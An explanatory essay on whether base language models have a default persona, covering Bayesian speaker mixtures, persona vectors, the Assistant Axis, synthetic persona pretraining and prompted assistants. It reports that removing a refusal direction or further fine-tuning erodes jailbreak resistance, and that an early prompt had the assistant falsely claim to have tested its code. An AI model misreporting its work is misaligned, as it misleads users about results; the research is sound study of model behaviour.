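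How far a bare context leaves the speaker undetermined depends on the corpus. Recent corpora include chatbot-written text and question-and-answer data, which make the speaker somewhat less open, and a bare question may give a lot of weight to a helpful, assistant-like one. If one speaker had 90% of the weight, two runs would agree on the speaker at least 81% of the time. The training penalty favours matching the mixture of speakers in the corpus, so a sufficiently lopsided corpus would give a base model something close to a default persona, but a corpus of mixed human writing gives no such reason to expect one.

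### How a run settles on a speaker

If the speaker is open at the start, why doesn't a single run read like a crowd? Each sentence the model generates joins the context, and the context reweights the speakers. For two candidates, Bayes' theorem takes a simple form:

new odds of A to B = old odds × p(sentence | A) / p(sentence | B)

If the odds start even and each sentence in the run is three times as likely under A as under B, the odds favor A by 3 to 1 after one sentence, 9 to 1 after two, and 243 to 1 after five, when the probability of A is 0.996. The model now gives little probability to sentences characteristic of B, and the rest of the run will sound like A.

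This does not mean that the model favoured A from the start, because the sentences could have gone the other way. Suppose each speaker writes only weather forecasts. A predicts rain with probability 0.75 and sunshine with 0.25, and B does the reverse. At even odds, the model produces each forecast half the time. A forecast of rain raises the probability of A to 0.75, and a forecast of sunshine lowers it to 0.25. The average of the two is 0.5, where it began. The same is true for any set of speakers and sentences:

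Σᵤ p(u | c) p(A | c, u) = p(A | c)

Each term on the left is the probability that the speaker is A and the next utterance is u. Summing over every possible u gives the probability that the speaker is A.

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) relies on a theorem by Joseph Doob, which implies that a martingale confined between fixed limits, such as a probability, eventually approaches a fixed value. In the weather example, about half of all long runs end with the probability of A close to 1, and the other half end with it close to 0. An ideal run thus settles on one speaker, and each speaker's chance of being that one equals the weight set by the prompt. The run settles completely only if the speakers write differently. If A and B differed only in their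 views on fishing, a run that never mentioned fishing would not change the odds.

### Do models update like an ideal mixture?

Real networks are not built to apply Bayes' theorem, so whether they behave as if they did has to be tested. Much of the research on this question concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without its weights changing. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) gives the example of a prompt that states the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", for which GPT-3 ranked "Polish" as the most likely next word.

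They explain this with a hidden source behind each document, such as the usual pattern of an encyclopedia biography. To predict a document's later sentences well, a model must infer its source from the earlier ones, and it can infer a source from the examples in a prompt in the same way. Their equation has the same form as the mixture formula, with a source in place of a speaker. They prove that the weight of every wrong source shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, if each example provides more information about the right source than is lost at the unnatural joins between examples.

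To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, generated from five hidden sources. The networks' accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When every training document came from one source, more examples gave no improvement, so the mixture was necessary for this kind of learning. Examples from sources absent from the training data didn't help either. This suggests that reweighting can only produce personas from speakers, or ingredients of speakers, that were in the training data. Putting the same four examples in a different order changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, which conflicts with ideal updating because the order of independent pieces of evidence should make no difference.

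*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question because it tests only base models, with up to about 15 billion parameters, and uses ordinary sentences. For example, it measures how the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" changes the odds a model gives that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. The paper takes the probability the model gives that sentence when the speaker loves each author, uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how much the log odds should change, and compares the result with the actual change in the model's log odds.

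Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the required and actual changes generally rose with model size, from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in the largest Qwen 2.5 model. But the actual changes were too small in every model. A line fitted through the results had a slope between 0.30 and 0.48, whereas ideal updating would give a slope of 1.

We can apply that shortfall to the run that reached 243 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B had a slope of 0.457. If this held for every sentence, a factor of 3 would shrink to 3^0.457, or about 1.65, and five sentences would give odds of about 12 to 1. B would still lose weight, but more slowly, keeping 8% instead of 0.4%. The calculation is rough because Imran and colleagues tested one piece of evidence at a time. They suspect that the improbable wording of their evidence contributed to the shortfall. Random error in the required changes would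 also flatten the fitted line.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* directly tested how evidence for a persona accumulates, though in chat models. The main experiments gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered yes or no to statements as, say, a narcissist or a moral nihilist would. As the number of exchanges grows, the probability that the next answer matches the persona stays low at first, climbs steeply and then levels off. Bayes' theorem predicts this S-shape, because a steady rise in the log odds produces an S-shaped rise in the probability. A Bayesian model of this kind predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98.

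Fitting the curves required the evidence to grow more slowly than the number of examples N, in proportion to N^(1−α) with α between 0 and 1. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same rule and attributes the diminishing returns to correlation between observations. An ideal reader would also learn less from a person's fifth cynical remark than from her first, so slower growth does not by itself count against ideal updating. The factor of 3 per sentence assumes that each sentence provides fresh evidence. But an S-curve with several adjustable parameters can fit many processes, so a good fit does not establish that the network stores anything like a table of weights over speakers.

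Newer tests still find the discrepancy. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) gave seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters evidence over several turns. In one task the evidence came through a user's persona, so the model had to infer both the persona and the facts behind it. Larger models were better at inferring hidden quantities and occasionally matched the exact Bayesian answer, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of outcomes. In terms of the mixture formula, a model could have good weights over speakers and still predict the next utterance badly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) concludes that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context. Both papers test estimation or belief revision, which a model may handle worse than the ordinary text continuation that pretraining rewards.

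### Drift within a run

A model that updates ideally has no tendency to drift towards one speaker as it generates text. Falck and colleagues tested this property using coin flips, with the coin's unknown bias standing in for the speaker. They showed models 50 simulated flips and had them generate more. Since the order of flips carries no information, an ideal model should, averaged over many runs, give heads the same probability on the 75th flip as on the 51st.

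Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of an ideal updater, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 flips, they left that range more often. When Falck and colleagues replaced the coin flips with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short invented patient records. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They use the term "introspective hallucinations" for changes in a model's average prediction that come only from text it generated itself.

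A persona may drift in a long text even if nothing in the prompt causes it, because a small error rate makes a deviation likely over many steps. If a model deviates from ideal updating with probability p at each step, the probability of at least one deviation in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p at 0.01, that is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

The models in this test date from 2020 to 2023, and coin flips leave out nearly everything that makes a speaker recognisable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been through post-training, and Falck and colleagues suggest this may be why both did worse on coin flips than the largest GPT-3 model. Part of the departure may therefore be specific to chat models. More importantly, these failures do not give the model a default persona. Weak updating leaves the speaker less settled within a run, and drift can move a run away from the speaker it began with, but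 nothing makes two runs from a bare context produce the same speaker.

### Documents with several speakers

The convergence example treats z as one person, but many documents have more than one speaker. Suppose five sentences have brought the odds that A is speaking to 243 to 1, and then a paragraph ends. If there is a 30% chance that the other speaker takes over at a paragraph break, the probability that A speaks next drops from 0.996 to 0.70. The model still has all its information about A, who may return two lines later with the same opinions.

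For such documents, z has to represent all the speakers and whose turn it is. Xie and colleagues' artificial documents are similar, with a source that stays fixed for a whole document and a hidden state that changes from token to token. A run can then settle on an interview between a particular journalist and a particular minister without ever settling on one voice. A user who wants a single speaker has to provide a context in which only one person would go on talking.

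For some text, z has to cover more than characters. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) prefer "perspective" to "character" because some text, such as log files written by an automatic process or code written by thousands of people, doesn't come from a single character. A mixture model has to include these sources because their regularities help to predict the text, but they have no biography for a run to settle on.

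### Lower temperatures

The argument assumes that the program samples from the model's unmodified distribution. A temperature below 1 violates this assumption and can make a model appear to have a persona. Suppose the choice between A, B and C depends on one token, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the probability that two runs agree rises from 0.38 to 0.50. Greedy decoding would choose A every time.

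The model has learned nothing more about the speaker in either case, but the answers' frequencies across runs no longer match the probabilities the model assigns them, and B and C appear less often than they did in the corpus. The agreement also applies only to that exact prompt. Rewording the question may make a different option the most common, so a greedy procedure can yield a lawyer for one wording and a doctor for another. A good model will usually stay with its earlier answer if that answer is in the context, but the answer has no influence if the second question comes in a fresh conversation.

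### Contexts that seem irrelevant

If the context sets the weights over speakers, even text unrelated to character may change which speaker answers. Kovač and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with no assigned persona. They gave it questionnaires on ten personal values and six cultural ones. Some questions followed short chats about chess, grammar or jokes, or opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles on music genres. Others were formatted as a chat message, a configuration file, LaTeX or computer code. They asked every question separately, used greedy decoding, and repeated each questionnaire with 50 random orders of the answer options.

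The topic of the chat and the layout of the question each significantly changed all sixteen scores, and the music paragraphs changed thirteen. Laying out the questions as C++ code instead of chat lowered the scores for benevolence, universalism and self-direction, and a chat about jokes produced a higher score for indulgence than a chat about grammar. Kovač and colleagues conclude that treating a language model as an individual is a mistake, and propose treating it as a superposition of perspectives, with each prompt selecting one.

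Their main result concerns a single chat model, now old, so it is indirect evidence about base models. It does suggest that, at least in 2023, post-training had not made the speaker independent of the context. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) studies a similar question more broadly, measuring both a model's stated beliefs and the actions it chooses before and after a context builds up. Some of these contexts build up as the model reads or does research, with nobody trying to persuade it.

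A model that mixes many speakers should shift in this way, but the shifts don't show that it weights those speakers correctly. People who write C++ and people who chat online may differ in their values, and a model that matched its corpus would then answer differently in the two formats. The difference may also come from a quirk of the network that doesn't correspond to any group of authors. It would help to check whether programmers' comments in the corpus express less benevolence than forum posts, and whether the gap is as large as the model's answers suggest.

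## What pretraining learns about characters

The training penalty favours no single speaker, but it does reward a network for learning what speakers are like. People call the result "personas in base models", which can mean three different things:

- The model represents traits. Its activations differ in a regular way between, for example, cruel text and kind text.
- The model can produce a character. Given a suitable prompt, it writes text in which somebody with those traits acts or speaks.
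- The model has a character of its own. The same speaker keeps turning up when the prompt asks for nobody in particular.

Recognising a trait, portraying it convincingly and having it are different things, so evidence that a base model does one may not settle whether it does the others. For example, a reader can recognise malice without being able to write a convincing villain, and a novelist can write convincing villains without being malicious.

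### Extracting a trait from a base model

The most direct evidence that base models represent traits comes from persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Researchers developed the method for finding these vectors on chat models, which they can instruct to be evil. A base model may continue such an instruction as text instead of following it, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced it with a third-person description of their character Alex. In one description Alex sets out to hurt people and enjoys it, and in the other he is a natural helper with firm ethics. The prompt then begins a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet, and the model writes what happens next.

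The researchers combined five pairs of descriptions with 20 situations to get 100 continuations for each persona. A judge model scored every continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed on both. The vector v is the difference between the average activation for continuations that show the trait and the average for those that show its opposite.

Any two sets of text will give some difference, so the vector means little until someone shows that it affects what the model writes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this by steering the model as it continued 20 new, neutral situations, ten times each. They set the steering strength α to c · μ/‖v‖, where μ is the average size of the activations at the steered layer and ‖v‖ is the length of the vector v, so c is the size of the push as a fraction of the average activation size. This scaling matters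 when comparing checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, because activations change a good deal in size between them. The effect of a vector is the judge's trait score with steering minus the score without it.

The main experiments covered 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, which is in the same family as the 32-billion-parameter model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of training. Earlier checkpoints produced text that was incoherent or didn't show the trait, so there was nothing to average into a vector, and the network may represent traits even sooner. The four traits developed at different rates. The evil vector was close to its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one still barely worked at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest this is because malice is common online and simple to express, whereas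 humour takes more linguistic skill. That is plausible, but four traits are too few to test it.

Their results also show that a model can represent a trait before it can reliably write a character who has it. During pretraining, the share of continuations that showed the trait when the description called for it generally rose. The steering effect, which measures representation, did not follow the same curve. Vectors from checkpoints that seldom produced an evil Alex could steer as strongly as vectors from much later checkpoints.

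### What changes later in training

The earliest usable vectors point in a rather different direction from those at the end of pretraining, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees). This similarity is weak but unlikely to be due to chance, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine near zero. Most of the change happened early, and neighbouring checkpoints always had similar vectors.

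The continuations changed along with the geometry of the vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil continuations by motive and found that harm for its own sake became more common early in training, while harm as a means to an end was frequent throughout. The sycophantic continuations became less evasive about other people's bad ideas. The vectors for evil and impolite moved in parallel, which suggests that the two traits may not be fully separate in the network.

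Post-training did not erase these directions. Vectors from early base checkpoints still changed the finished chat model's behaviour, and vectors from later checkpoints generally had a larger effect. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impolite vector. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened at the next stage, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning made little further difference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues infer that the chat model's default character, the Assistant, is closer to an arrangement of traits formed in pretraining than to something new. The transfer results are weaker evidence for this inference than for the survival of the directions. They show that the network still responds to the evil vector, for example, but not that the default character depends on it.

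They repeated the analysis on Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model with a different data mix and training recipe. Vectors were already present at its earliest available checkpoint, 210 billion tokens or 1.4% of the way through pretraining. This supports early formation but does not confirm the figure of 0.22%. Most vectors also transferred to the post-trained Apertus, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion of the roughly 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect. At least for that trait, a direction that steers a base model does not always steer the chat model made from it.

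### What a trait direction leaves out

The subtraction that produces a persona vector removes most of what would make Alex a particular person. Both averages come from continuations about a man called Alex in the same situations, so whatever the two versions of him share cancels out. The remainder is the difference between malicious and kind text. It contains no information about Alex's biography, knowledge or manner of speaking, or about which other traits tend to accompany malice. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that they analyze only traits and leave whole characters to future work.

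Even for a single trait, evil, a base model seems to have learned several variants that different kinds of text bring out, rather than one evil character. Besides the vector from descriptions, they built one from short dialogues in which Alex speaks and another from stories, with examples of evil in the prompt instead of a description. Any two of the three vectors had a cosine below 0.5. Without steering, continuations scored 1.6 out of 100 for evil on average, and the three vectors raised that by 10 to 13 points. Each vector had some effect on the other formats, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not statistically significant. The kind of evil also varied, with the description vector producing more retaliation for wounded pride and the dialogue vector producing more harm in the name of a moral cause and hardly any sadism.

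The same experiment gives a rough measure of how well a base model produces a described character. In the final model, 72% of the continuations from descriptions passed the filter, compared with 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues. The model was much better at saying what an evil Alex would do than at writing his lines. But only the descriptions state his character explicitly, so the gap may reflect the clarity of the prompt as much as the difficulty of speaking in character. The passages are also short and cover one man in one situation, so they do not show whether the model would keep his character consistent over a longer text.

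To test whether a base model represents whole personas and not just individual traits, one could give it several posts by one author, then check whether its activations predict that author's reaction to an unrelated subject better than scores for individual traits do. Andreas's toy network came close to this, since its activations revealed which type of author had written a text, but it only had to distinguish three types.

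### From traits to roles

Roles such as librarian, smuggler or oracle combine many traits, so they are closer to whole characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped 275 roles in three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model marked whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then computed vectors for each role by averaging the model's activations separately over the full and partial performances. They also recorded 1,200 answers to the same questions from each model behaving normally.

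A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the directions along which the role vectors differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. The direction that accounted for the most variation was much the same in all three models. Roles like bard, ghost and trickster were at one end, and evaluator, analyst and consultant were at the other. The default Assistant was 3% of the full range from the consultant end.

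This led Lu and colleagues to define the Assistant Axis directly, as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors:

a = h̄(Assistant) − (1/N) Σ rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the vector of a fully played role and N is the number of such roles. The result closely resembles the main direction of variation, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. But because a compares a chat model's default with the other roles it plays, computing it requires a model that already has a default.

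To test how much of this map comes from pretraining, Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the answers that the chat version had written while playing the 275 roles. They recorded the base model's activations and ran the rest of the analysis as before. The main directions were nearly identical to those of the chat model, so Lu and colleagues conclude that pretraining probably produced these directions.

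The comparison shows that the base network distinguishes a bard from a consultant when it reads their answers, which supports the claim about representation. It is much weaker evidence about what the base model would write, because the chat model wrote those answers and so set how each role sounds, including which ones get theatrical prose. A base model might have written a quite different oracle. Some similarity was also to be expected, because post-training begins from the base model's weights and both networks processed the same words. Having the base model write its own answers, from prompts suited to it, would be a fairer test but harder to run.

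### Steering base models towards the Assistant

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models. Each prompt was the start of an unspecified speaker's self-description, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". Each base model wrote 400 completions of each prompt at every steering strength, and a judge model sorted them by the purpose or traits they mentioned.

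When the models were steered towards the Assistant, more of the speakers had supportive or professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and fewer described a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often. Other changes depended on the model. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's mentioned creativity and curiosity less. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters that the base model had already learned, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

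The openings may have favoured that conclusion, since people write "My job is to" far more often than machines do, so a human answer to such a prompt is not strong evidence that the axis has no association with AI before post-training. The experiment does show that a direction taken from a chat model has an intelligible effect on characters in its base model. This fits the persona selection model, the proposal by Marks and colleagues that post-training selects and refines one of the characters learned in pretraining.

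Lu and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that base models have a character of their own. They had to steer the models to make helpful professionals more common. The completions varied so much that the judge had to summarise each in a few words before anyone could choose categories for them.

### Do recent base models speak as chatbots by default?

People who experiment with base models disagree about whether they have a default persona. In forum discussions, some describe GPT-J, a base model from 2021, as an impersonal language machine. They say its output may contain many voices, one voice or none, and that any characters that appear are temporary. Others report that base models seem to have personas by default and that later training makes them impersonal. Part of the disagreement is over what "default persona" means, since a model can adopt a persona whenever it writes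 human-sounding text without adopting the same one each time. Both sides rely on their own impressions of particular models, which don't prove either view but are useful for deciding what to measure.

Recent corpora contain chatbot text, which is a more specific reason to expect a default speaker. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, measured how often two small base models speak in the first person as an AI. Pythia-410M was trained on a corpus that predates the spread of chatbot transcripts, and OLMo 2 1B on a later one that includes some. The test put ten questions about inner life into five framings, including a plain question and answer, a story in which someone questions a chatbot, and a statement that the system has no inner life followed by the question. Each checkpoint produced 25 continuations for every combination of question and framing, or 1,250 in total.

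Across all checkpoints, 62 of Pythia's 42,500 continuations (0.15%) contained a first-person claim to be an AI, and on inspection all 62 were accidental. The final OLMo 2 base model made such claims in 1.8% of continuations. Over OLMo 2's whole training run, 74% of these claims occurred in the story about a chatbot, and only 0.8% of answers to the plain question included one. Third-person references to AI were far more common, at 29% of all continuations. OLMo 2's base model could evidently write about a chatbot, and write a chatbot's lines in a story, without adopting that voice for an ordinary question.

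Šekrst had predicted that training on the later corpus would make a model habitually describe itself as a chatbot, but the rate of such self-descriptions stopped rising early in a four-trillion-token training run. One possible explanation is that these phrases are rare in pretraining text and much more common in fine-tuning dialogues. "As an AI language model" appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma v1.7, which Šekrst used as a stand-in for OLMo 2's own corpus, and about 2,660 times per billion in the supervised fine-tuning dialogues. After supervised fine-tuning, 31.1% of continuations contained a first-person claim to be an AI.

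A forum post, *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, reports much higher rates in a larger and more recent base model, Olmo 3 32B. The model answered 22 questions about its identity, eight times each, in a layout that labels one speaker "User" and the other "Assistant". Without fine-tuning, it claimed to be GPT in 25.6% of samples, Claude in 4.0%, DeepSeek in 4.0% and Gemini in 2.3%. It named some model in half of all samples. In one sample, when asked whom it worked for, it answered that it was an AI assistant there to help.

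The contrast with OLMo 2 1B could be due to size, date or the prompts. The word "Assistant" is itself a cue, and asking who made the speaker implies that somebody did. These answers therefore show which speaker the model associates with that layout, but not which speaker it would produce from a context without these cues. The speaker also varied between samples. If the rates were the same for every question, two samples would give the same one of those four identities only about 7% of the time.

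The source of the habit is also uncertain. The post counts 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus and 65,831 of DeepSeek, which is consistent with the model learning the habit from web text. But the synthetic instruction data in the last part of its base training could also have taught it how an assistant answers. Among the nine base models in the post, all except Pythia mostly called themselves GPT when they claimed an identity, although two Qwen 3.5 base models also called themselves Qwen quite often. The post takes the Qwen answers as a sign that Qwen's developers put identity data into pretraining. A character that seems to come from web text may therefore sometimes come from data that a developer added.

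### A style that comes with a name

The same forum post gives better evidence of what the network had learned about chatbots as characters. It describes fine-tuning Olmo 3 32B on answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing every example that mentioned a model or an AI company. After training on answers written by Claude Sonnet 4, the model identified itself as Claude in 52.8% of samples, compared with 2.8% after training on human-written answers. Since the fine-tuning data contained no model names, the model most likely learned to associate that writing style with the name Claude during pretraining. It identified itself as GPT in 70.5% of samples after training on GPT-4o's answers, compared with 45.5% after training on the human-written ones.

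This supports the claim that the base model had learned something about particular speakers, since it could infer a name from a writing style. The human-written answers nearly doubled the rate of claims to be GPT, apparently because practice at answering questions made an AI speaker more likely, and GPT was the AI the model had learned the most about. Another post, *who do llms self identify as*, proposes the same explanation for why many early chat models from other companies said that OpenAI had made them.

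A model can learn to claim another model's name without taking on its whole persona. In a further test, *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that a post-trained Qwen model claimed to be Claude 40.3% of the time after tuning on Claude's answers, compared with 4.0% after tuning on human-written answers. The model tuned on Claude's answers still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five samples, whereas Claude hedged. All these results come from one training run per setup and 22 identity questions, so only the large differences deserve much weight.

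### Putting a chosen persona into pretraining

If pretraining can teach a network about GPT and Claude by accident, a developer might use it to teach a persona deliberately. Minder and colleagues tried this with a method called Synthetic Persona Pretraining. They started with 500 billion tokens from the Olmo 3 corpus and a constitution, a written list of values for the intended assistant. A language model read part of a document and wrote a short first-person comment on it, as somebody with those values would. The researchers inserted the comment at that point in the document, after a special marker token. They did this for 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total. Half of these documents by volume were harmful and half were benign. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the training text.

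The training penalty applied to the documents and the comments but not to the marker, so the model learned what to write after a marker without learning to produce one. The mixture of speakers, p(u | c), still covered everybody in the corpus, while p(u | c, marker) came to favour one consistent commentator. This added a recognisable persona to the many others without turning the base model into it.

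Minder and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion. They included the comments throughout pretraining for some models, starting from what the paper calls token zero. Other models got the same comments only during the final stage, some got them in both periods, and an ordinary model never did. They trained another version without the penalty on harmful documents. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 single-turn conversations, with answers in the intended persona's voice.

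The 3-billion-parameter models trained on the comments from the start followed the constitution best. On two-choice moral dilemmas absent from training, they chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than models trained on the comments late. Their choices ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while those of all the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. However, models trained on the comments at the end resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to obtain harmful answers, at least as well as models trained on them only from the start.

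At the smaller scale, the advantage of early comments on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. Minder and colleagues take the greater advantage at the larger scale as a sign that the benefit grows with the pretraining budget. The comparison is encouraging, but two scales that differ in both parameters and training data are too few to establish a trend. They read the answers to the dilemmas from the probabilities the models gave to each option, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they write freely. We therefore know more about which choices these models favoured than about how they would behave in a long conversation.

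### Attaching the Assistant to the persona

These benefits depended on what Minder and colleagues call persona binding, the post-training step that attaches the Assistant to a persona learned in pretraining. When they fine-tuned the models on ordinary answers to the same prompts instead of answers in the persona's voice, early comments gave no extra benefit on the moral dilemmas. Reusing the pretraining marker in the chat layout made little difference by comparison.

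The researchers also tested for direct traces of the pretraining persona in the finished chat model. They removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions that called for that article. Averaged over five articles, the model with early comments cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning. The ordinary model had never seen the missing articles and never cited them, so the citations must have come from pretraining. However, the habit of citing an article can carry over without the value the article expresses.

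The binding was only partly robust. Changing the chat layout at test time, or removing the activation direction linked to refusals, destroyed most of the resistance to jailbreaks in every model. Choices on values degraded less, and the models with early comments still did better than the others. Further training on 60,000 chemistry lessons weakened those choices in all the models and raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the lessons largely prevented the damage.

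Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training determines which persona the Assistant adopts but cannot instill values that pretraining did not teach. They post-trained with only one round of supervised fine-tuning, so their experiment does not show what longer training with preferences or reinforcement learning could instill. It does show that a developer can add a chosen persona to a corpus written by many other people, using about half a percent more text, and later attach an assistant to that persona.

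The grammatical person of the comments also mattered. In smaller experiments with 1.7-billion-parameter models, those trained on third-person comments or neutral summaries of the documents followed the constitution about as well as the ordinary model. First-person comments worked clearly better. Šekrst found a similar divide in OLMo 2, whose corpus contained plenty of text about chatbots but little written in a chatbot's voice. Apparently, a model can be trained on a great deal of text about a character without learning to answer as that character.

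## How a prompt makes a base model play a part

A base model that has learned many characters needs more than a question to play one of them. A developer has to supply a context in which that character's answer is the most likely text to come next. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter base model Gopher, shows three continuations of the prompt "What am I thinking?", none of which is a reply. In one, Gopher wrote about lying awake at 12:37 on a Friday night. In another, it began a blog post about films to see after the Golden Globes. In the third, it added more questions, such as "Where am I headed?"

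The usual way to make a base model play a part is with a dialogue prompt, a text placed before the conversation that describes a speaker and often includes sample turns. Users usually don't see it. Marks and colleagues describe the prompt's effect as conditioning in the sense used in probability theory: the added text changes which continuations are probable, while the model's weights stay the same.

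### One prompt, part by part

Suppose a museum wants to let visitors talk to Edith, an invented lighthouse keeper. A program builds the context from the first five parts below and applies the last one to the output.

| Part | In the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | "What follows is a conversation between Edith, who kept the Carrow Point light for thirty years, and a museum visitor. Edith is blunt and hates fuss." | Makes a dialogue with a retired keeper more probable |
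| Named turns | Every speech starts on a new line with the speaker's name and a colon | Makes strict alternation between two people more probable |
| Sample exchanges | A visitor asks whether she was lonely, and Edith answers that she had a radio and far too many gulls | Makes short, dry, first-person answers more probable |
| The user's line | A real visitor types "Did you ever lose a ship?" and the program adds it under the name Visitor | Makes an answer about shipwrecks more probable |
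| Cue | Edith's name and a colon, with nothing after them | Makes Edith the next speaker |
| Stop rule | The program cuts the output where the visitor's name and a colon appear | Hands the turn back to the real visitor |

We can split the probability of a good answer into three factors:

P(Edith answers in character) = P(dialogue) × P(Edith speaks next | dialogue) × P(in character | Edith speaks)

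With only the preamble and the visitor's question, the factors might be 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which gives 0.12. The text could turn into a museum leaflet, the visitor could carry on talking, or Edith could sound like a tour guide. Sample exchanges might raise the first factor to 0.95 and the third to 0.8, and the cue might raise the second to 0.99, which gives about 0.75. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a vivid description alone may not be enough, since it does little to determine who speaks next.

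Sample exchanges can also show behaviour that would take a long time to describe. In the Gopher prompt, the user types nonsense letters and Gopher asks them to rephrase. When the user mentions a tingling leg, Gopher recommends seeing a doctor. Shanahan and colleagues explain that when a prompt combines a description with samples, and the model has generalised well, the most plausible continuation is what we would expect from someone who fits the description and talks as in the samples.

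The model treats the user's line as evidence about the character it is playing, as well as a question to answer. In a transcript from *Scaling Language Models*, the developers' prompt specifies an assistant, but one sentence from the user proposing a game is enough to have that assistant pretend to be Ada Lovelace for several turns. Gopher gives her year of birth as 1815 and names Lord Byron as her father. When the user tells it to stop pretending, it again describes itself as a language model and an AI assistant.

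The stop rule is necessary because a transcript doesn't normally end after one answer. After Edith's answer, the most likely next text is the visitor's name and another question, and a base model will write both. For Gopher, the program sampled until the model produced a blank line followed by the user's name and a colon, or until it reached a maximum length. It then removed any such blank line and name, and waited for the real user. On the next turn, the program sends the whole conversation so far, so the prompt includes the poem that a request such as "Now write one in Spanish" refers to.

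The Gopher program also used nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, here 0.8, and drops the rest. If London has a probability of 0.6, Ohio 0.3 and Lagos 0.1, it keeps London and Ohio and picks London twice as often as Ohio. This makes one improbable token less likely to lead the text out of the scene, but it also removes some unusual things that a character might say.

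### The first prompted assistants

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used this method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* to turn Anthropic's base models, which had 13 million to 52 billion parameters, into assistants. Their prompt was a set of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning, before the team had built any tests.

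The team then wrote about 200 test questions on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other matters, each with a better and a worse response. They scored each response a to a query q by log[P(a | q)/P(a)], which measures how much the query raises the response's probability. This allows for differences in length between responses. With the prompt, the models favoured the better response more often, and their accuracy increased more with model size.

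Scores also rose on the questions about harm, although the assistant never resists a harmful request in the 14 conversations. We would expect this if the model infers a speaker from the samples, because someone so considerate would probably not help build a bomb. However, this is a weak test, because it compares the probabilities of two ready-made responses rather than examining what the model would write, and the same team wrote both the prompt and the questions.

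Askell and colleagues also collected about 6,000 judgements from crowdworkers who talked to two models at once and picked the more helpful and honest reply. The full prompt, which contained fourteen sample conversations, did better than a prompt with only one. The researchers left out unprompted models, which would have been very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format, so the result doesn't measure how much the first conversation contributes.

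On two tests of writing Python functions, the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. All the models had received extra training on code. In the layout for these tests, the assistant falsely said, just before its code, that it had tested the function itself and knew it was correct. Code that follows such a claim is probably correct more often than code that doesn't, so the claim may account for part of the large models' improvement.

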